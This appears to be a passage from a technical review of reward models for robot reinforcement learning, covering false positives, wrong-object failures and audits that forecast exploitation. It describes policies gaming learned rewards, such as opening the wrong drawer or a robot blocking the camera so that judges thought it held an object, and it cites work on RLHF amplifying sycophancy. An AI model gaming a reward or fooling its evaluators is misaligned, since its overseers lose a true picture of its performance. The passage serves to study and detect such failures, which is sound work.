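The researchers also read some of Gemma's written reasoning for attempts it misjudged. The reasoning often included a doubt about the attempt, but Gemma still accepted it. In one video, the robot dropped an apple before reaching the bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. This was an informal reading of a small share of the errors, but it suggests that people should check accepted rollouts closely when the decisive detail is hard to see.

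### Motion without effect, wrong objects and changed wording

A random sample of rollouts may contain few of the failures that look most like success. The RRM-Bench-1K videos include such failures by design, such as pressing a switch that doesn't flip or putting an object in the wrong place. Liang, Lin and colleagues counted a failed execution as falsely credited if its final score reached the median for completed executions of the same task.

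Robometer, Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol gave false credit to few of these failures, while VLAC-Cut, VLAC-8B and TOPReward gave it to at least half. Wrong destinations were especially hard to detect from moment to moment. General-purpose VLMs often lowered their progress estimate when the robot dropped an object, but were hardly more likely to lower it after a wrong placement than at any other time. A correct grasp and a smooth release look like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. An engineer can add deliberate wrong-object and wrong-place attempts to the audit, but should report them separately because the policy may make these mistakes at a different rate.

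Success detectors can also fail when the camera doesn't show enough to judge the rollout, and none of the 27 evaluators in the benchmark could report this problem. People labeling rollouts should therefore have an "unclear" option. Extra cameras also help. Five reward models with separate inputs for several cameras did better with a poor view and two additional views than with one good view alone.

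The wording of the instruction can change a verdict too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, paired 2,390 robot trajectories with 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. They used three other language models to filter out rewordings that changed the meaning. Scores of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as failure, and scores of 4 or 5 as success. When the rewording switched from describing the action to describing the goal, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory verdicts on 61% of trajectories. The rate was 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9% to 11% for the two RoboReward models.

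Across 11 models, those that gave contradictory verdicts on more trajectories also tended to do worse at choosing the best of 20 trajectories (the correlation with regret was 0.88). Jeung and colleagues didn't train policies against the models. In RL, the instruction usually stays the same throughout a run, so an error caused by its wording won't average out over episodes. The audit should therefore use the exact wording that the reward model will receive in training. For the detector, the engineer can try several rewordings and have people check the rollouts where the verdicts differ. In a test of two models, about seven rewordings exposed most of the contradictions.

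### Why false positives usually do more harm

If errors strike at random, false positives and missed successes weaken the learning signal equally. With a 0-or-1 reward, the average reward is

(1 − specificity) + true success rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

so losing 0.1 of either sensitivity or specificity reduces the benefit of succeeding more often by the same amount. False positives are usually worse because they often depend on a behavior that the policy can learn to repeat.

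Suppose a policy opens the correct drawer in 10% of attempts, opens the wrong one in 30% and misses both handles in 60%. If the reward model always counts opening either drawer as a success, RL doesn't favor the correct one. Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps correct and wrong openings in their original 1:3 ratio. As the penalty becomes very weak, the policy approaches 25% correct-drawer and 75% wrong-drawer attempts, and its success rate under the reward model approaches 100%.

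Suppose the reward model rejects both failures but recognizes only half of the successes, perhaps because the arm hides the drawer in the others. The policy learns to open the drawer in the way the reward model recognizes, and its true success rate approaches 100%.

In simulation, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (*From Demonstrations to Rewards*, 2026) saw false positives damage training. They used a VLM, without further training, as a 0-or-1 reward for a nut-assembly task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five seeds, the policies collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

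Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the VLM's instruction before training. It takes three to ten demonstrations and cuts each one off after every time step, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts. A second VLM looks at the errors and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps a proposal if it improves

specificity + 0.01 × sensitivity

on these clips, for a total of 100 rounds. The tiny weight on sensitivity makes avoiding false positives almost the only goal.

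This scoring can favor a useless instruction. An instruction that makes the VLM reject everything has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, for a total of 1. One that leads the VLM to accept 90% of successes and 1% of unfinished attempts scores lower, at 0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered after reaching a reject-everything instruction, so they repeated the search from different starting points, with different VLMs proposing the changes, and kept the best result.

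Missed successes are the greater danger when a policy rarely succeeds. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts and the reward model recognizes one success in ten, only 0.5% of attempts succeed and are rewarded. The chance of no rewarded success in 100 training episodes is then 61%, compared with 0.6% for a perfect reward model. This reward model would get a perfect score in an audit of failures alone, so the audit needs some successes too. If the policy produces too few, a person can demonstrate the task.

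### Does an audit's error rate predict the final policy?

None of these studies measured the false-positive rates of several rewards on one policy's rollouts and then trained that policy against each reward. Demo2Reward comes closest to isolating the effect of verdict errors, because it changed only the VLM's instruction and kept its weights fixed. The rewritten instructions led to better policies on a range of simulated tasks. On a real robot, training with the reward from the rewritten instruction gave results comparable to training with true rewards. But the rewriting could also have helped the VLM recognize successes it had missed, so the gain may not come only from fewer false positives.

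An audit can be misleading when its failures differ from those in training, as the comparison of Robometer and RoboReward shows. Robometer did modestly better on the 100 recordings and also trained the better policy. But its lead was little guide to how often RoboReward would accept the wrong object during training on the bowl task, because the failures in the recordings were drops, spills and attempts that stalled or ended early.

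## Which reward errors appear only when a policy is trained against the reward?

If a reward model overrates behavior that the starting policy never produces, only training can reveal the error. Other errors exist before training but seem to appear during it, because the usual checks hide them in an average. In the best-documented robot example, training against a learned reward made a policy open both the requested drawer and the wrong one more often. The starting policy's rollouts already contained evidence of the error, but to see it, an engineer would have needed to label which drawer each failed attempt had opened.

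### Success and the wrong behavior rose together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The simulator supplied these labels, while the reward models received only eight video frames and the instruction.

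The starting policy, cloned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Each PPO run then trained this policy for 5,040 episodes, updating all 252 million parameters of the network that generates the movements. In the Robometer runs, the only reward was Robometer's success probability at the last frame. The table gives changes in percentage points with 95% intervals.

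| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer with its published RL recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Simulator's task completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The reward caused the difference, since every run used the same task, starting policy and algorithm. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to 4.1 points in the five completion runs. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results.

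The success rate alone showed a clear improvement with Robometer, but it overstated the gain. Success rose by 10.0 points across all eight Robometer runs, and 5.1 of those points came from attempts that opened both drawers. With the completion reward, such attempts accounted for 3.7 of the 14.5 points gained.

Luo and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after completion training. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rate between the two rewards is 4 to 25 percentage points. These trials show that the behavior carries over to a real arm, but not whether RL on the arm itself would have produced it. However, Robometer also scored wrong-object failures too highly on real video, giving those of the starting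 policy an average of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures.

Robometer produced no false positives in the bowl experiment of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues. It may have failed on the drawers because they differ mainly in position, whereas a bowl looks different from the other objects on a table. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence that a reward model will work on another.

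### Why the usual checks pass

On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, which looks respectable. But 352 of the 424 failures were ordinary ones, such as missing the handle, and only 72 opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two kinds:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.85

Robometer separated successes from ordinary failures 91% of the time, but from wrong-object failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. There were few wrong-object comparisons, so the many easier ones hid this weakness.

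Success also rises during training, because the policy replaces low-scoring attempts with any that score well. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the best possible policy multiplies the starting policy's frequency for each rollout by exp(score/λ), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. A smaller λ means the score is multiplied by a larger 1/λ, which increases optimization pressure.

Here is an invented example. Suppose 50% of a policy's rollouts stall and score 0.1, 20% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and 30% succeed and score 0.9. With a multiplier of 2, the weights are

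- stalled: 0.5 × exp(0.2) = 0.61
- wrong drawer: 0.2 × exp(1.4) = 0.81
- success: 0.3 × exp(1.8) = 1.81

Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.24, gives the second row below.

| Multiplier | Stalled | Wrong drawer | Success | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 19% | 25% | 56% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2% | 19% | 78% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 0.88 |

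The reward ranks all three outcomes correctly, yet wrong-drawer attempts become more common at first. Under weak optimization pressure, an outcome's share of rollouts increases if its average score is above the average of all rollouts. Wrong-drawer attempts initially meet that condition, with an average of 0.7 against 0.46 overall. The overall average rises as stalled attempts disappear, and once it passes 0.7, wrong-drawer attempts become less common.

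The share of wrong-drawer attempts shrinks only because successes score higher. If wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.95 instead, the success rate would reach 53% at a multiplier of 5, then fall to 36% at 20 and 11% at 50. Over-optimized language models show the same rise and fall.

Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse when they froze the policy and let RL choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs, a method similar to DSRL but more restricted. In two runs with GRPO and Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 episodes. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while Robometer's average score roughly doubled. Freezing the policy therefore does little to prevent the collapse if some noise inputs already lead the robot to the wrong drawer.

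### Forecasting exploitation from the starting policy

The same reasoning gives a forecast before any training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. Luo and colleagues turned it into a check for robot rewards:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation episodes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
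3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with.

For the drawer task, the check compares the average reward for wrong-drawer attempts with the average for all rollouts, since a wrong-drawer attempt can replace any other attempt. Robometer's average was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall, so the check flags it. The check also flags RoboReward, whose averages were 0.95 and 0.79. The check used 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a training run.

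A stacking task was a harder test of the rule. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the target and stacking the decoy in its place. Robometer tended to give higher scores when the robot stacked a cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was.

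The researchers fixed a prediction for each of three placements before training:

- With a nearly red decoy in the favored position, wrong-cube stacks scored 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted growth. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of episodes.
- With the two cubes swapped, the rule predicted no growth. Wrong-cube stacks fell from 18% to zero.
- With the cubes back in their first positions, but with the decoy sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue, the rule again predicted no growth. Wrong-cube stacks fell from 18% to zero.

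Training on true success eliminated wrong-cube stacks in all three placements, so the growth in the first one came from Robometer.

Choosing the right comparison takes some knowledge of the policy. In the swapped placement, wrong-cube stacks still scored about 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all rollouts, so an engineer using the drawer version of the rule would have raised a false alarm. The third prediction also required assuming that the policy would learn a single position preference for both decoys. Treating the nearly red decoy separately would have given the wrong prediction.

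Changing the reward had the predicted effect. After each simulated rollout, Luo and colleagues moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original place, re-rendered the video and scored it with Robometer. On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 ± 3.7. Re-rendering the video without moving anything back didn't help.

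A simpler repair, which gave no reward whenever another object had moved, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 episodes. Nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer slightly and so lost their reward.

The predictions were right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. This strongly supports the mechanism, but the studies cover only two tasks and three starting policies.

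### What the forecast cannot see

Reweighting can't add a behavior that is absent from the starting policy's rollouts, so the forecast misses such behavior, as does best-of-N. A behavior that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 512. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a case much like the blocked camera, in which a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so human judges thought it was holding the object.

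The rule predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Luo and colleagues estimated the size by reweighting the starting policy's rollouts until their average reward matched that of the trained policies, so the estimate requires training to be finished. For the main drawer experiment, the estimated rise in wrong-object failures was 7.2 points, compared with a measured rise of 10.2 points over all eight Robometer runs.

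Average scores can also mislead when training optimizes strongly against the reward, because the few highest-scoring rollouts then have the most influence on the policy. If most wrong-object failures score poorly but a handful score higher than any success, the reward may pass a check based on averages, and intense training may still favor that handful.

Finally, a test on labeled failures covers only the types of failure someone chose to label. Counting wrong-object failures, for example, won't detect a robot that opens the right drawer too violently. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that reward models often overrate such unsafe or careless behavior. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, a method that prompts a VLM (here GPT-5) to estimate progress, on real-robot videos from RoboArena. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the reward model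 gave the higher score to the same attempt as a human evaluator had.

The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring method, which added up the rewards over all time steps and so could favor longer attempts. But the models also rewarded mistakes within individual videos. When a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores. In another video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave high rewards.

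Tian and colleagues didn't train policies against these rewards. If the mechanism from *CriticHack* applies, training would make a careless pour more common wherever it scores above the policy's average attempt. The increase wouldn't show up in success labels if they were based only on whether most of the nuts reached the plate.

Examples of failures made the reward model GVL agree somewhat more with people. Written descriptions of typical failures barely changed this agreement, while adding videos of failures improved it by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for every moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. The examples came from the tasks being tested, so an engineer would need to collect some for each new task.

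### Does more pressure always require a better reward?

Liang, Lin and colleagues recommend ordering tests from least to most optimization pressure, because they hold that a reward must be more faithful to the task as that pressure grows. An engineer would first test the reward on recordings, then use it to select actions on the robot, then make small, controlled policy updates, and run full training last.

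In the frozen-policy runs of Luo and colleagues, strong pressure replaced successes with wrong-object failures, which fits the argument well. But more pressure isn't always worse. In the reweighting example, when successes score highest, weak pressure increases the wrong behavior and stronger pressure removes it.

Under weak selection pressure, the average score the reward gives each kind of failure therefore matters most, while under strong pressure the very top of its ranking does. A reward can get one right and the other wrong, so neither a good nor a bad result under weak pressure settles how it will behave in training.

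### Which cheap tests could have caught the wrong drawer?

All four could have, given labels for the kind of failure. With only success and failure labels, most would have made Robometer look good.

**Best-of-N.** Suppose Robometer always scored successes and wrong-object failures above ordinary failures but couldn't tell the two apart. Its scores on the starting policy's rollouts were close to this. Best-of-4 would then raise success from 17% to about 43%, but it would also raise wrong-object failures from 14% to about 35%. That second increase would be noticed only if wrong-object failures were counted separately.

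The choice of N matters too. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N changes the frequency of a behavior by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where g is 1 if a rollout shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, U is the share of rollouts that score no higher, and Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's rollouts. For N = 2, and if no scores tie, the behavior grows exactly when its average rank is above the middle. In the invented example, choosing the best of 2 raises wrong-drawer attempts from 20% to 24%, but choosing the best of 4 lowers them to 18%. An engineer who tested only N = 4 could miss a behavior that would grow in early training. The same pool and labels give the result for both.

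Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 drawer rollouts from a second starting policy and its trained successors by Robometer score. The top 256 contained 156 wrong-object failures, 100 successes and no ordinary failures. A policy trained to copy this selection, a method called reward-filtered cloning, would have learned mostly from attempts on the wrong drawer. Success labels alone would have shown only an improvement, from 30% successes in the full set to 39% in the selection.

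While preparing this second starting policy, the researchers briefly trained it by cloning weighted with Robometer's scores, and wrong-object failures rose from 1 to 7 of 32 episodes. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the increase is 2 to 36 percentage points, but these failures also rose later under RL.

**Short fine-tuning.** Starting from that second policy, five Robometer runs gave these average changes, in percentage points:

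| Share of the training run | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| One half | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Three quarters | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| All | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Both outcomes rose from the first checkpoint on, but each row is an average over 2,560 test episodes. Twenty trials on a robot could not detect a change of 0.7 points. Even the main experiment's larger rise, from 14% to 25% by the end of training, would take about 200 trials per policy to detect with 80% power. A short run would therefore also need labels for many of its training rollouts. A comparison run with true success as the reward would show whether the wrong behavior grows even without the learned reward.

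**Success-detector check.** An audit that separates failures by type would have found this error most directly. In 4,464 rollouts from the frozen-policy experiments, Robometer with its usual threshold of 0.6 accepted 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of successes and fewer than 2% of other failures. It also accepted the wrong-object failures about 60 steps earlier on average, so they avoided more of the per-step penalty under its published recipe.

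RoboReward would not have exposed the problem as the independent detector, because it gave wrong-object failures the same average score as successes. The engineer needs a person, a drawer sensor or a detector that can tell the drawers apart.

An engineer can use a recording of one correct attempt for a first test of whether a reward model can tell which drawer an instruction means. If the instruction is changed to name a different drawer, the score for the same video should drop sharply. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of test in a benchmark of 35 manipulation tasks. When Luo and colleagues tried it on successful attempts at the middle drawer, changing the instruction to the top drawer raised Robometer's average score from 0.68 to 0.75. Changing it to "pick up the cup" lowered the score to 0.01, so Robometer distinguished the kind of task but not the drawer.
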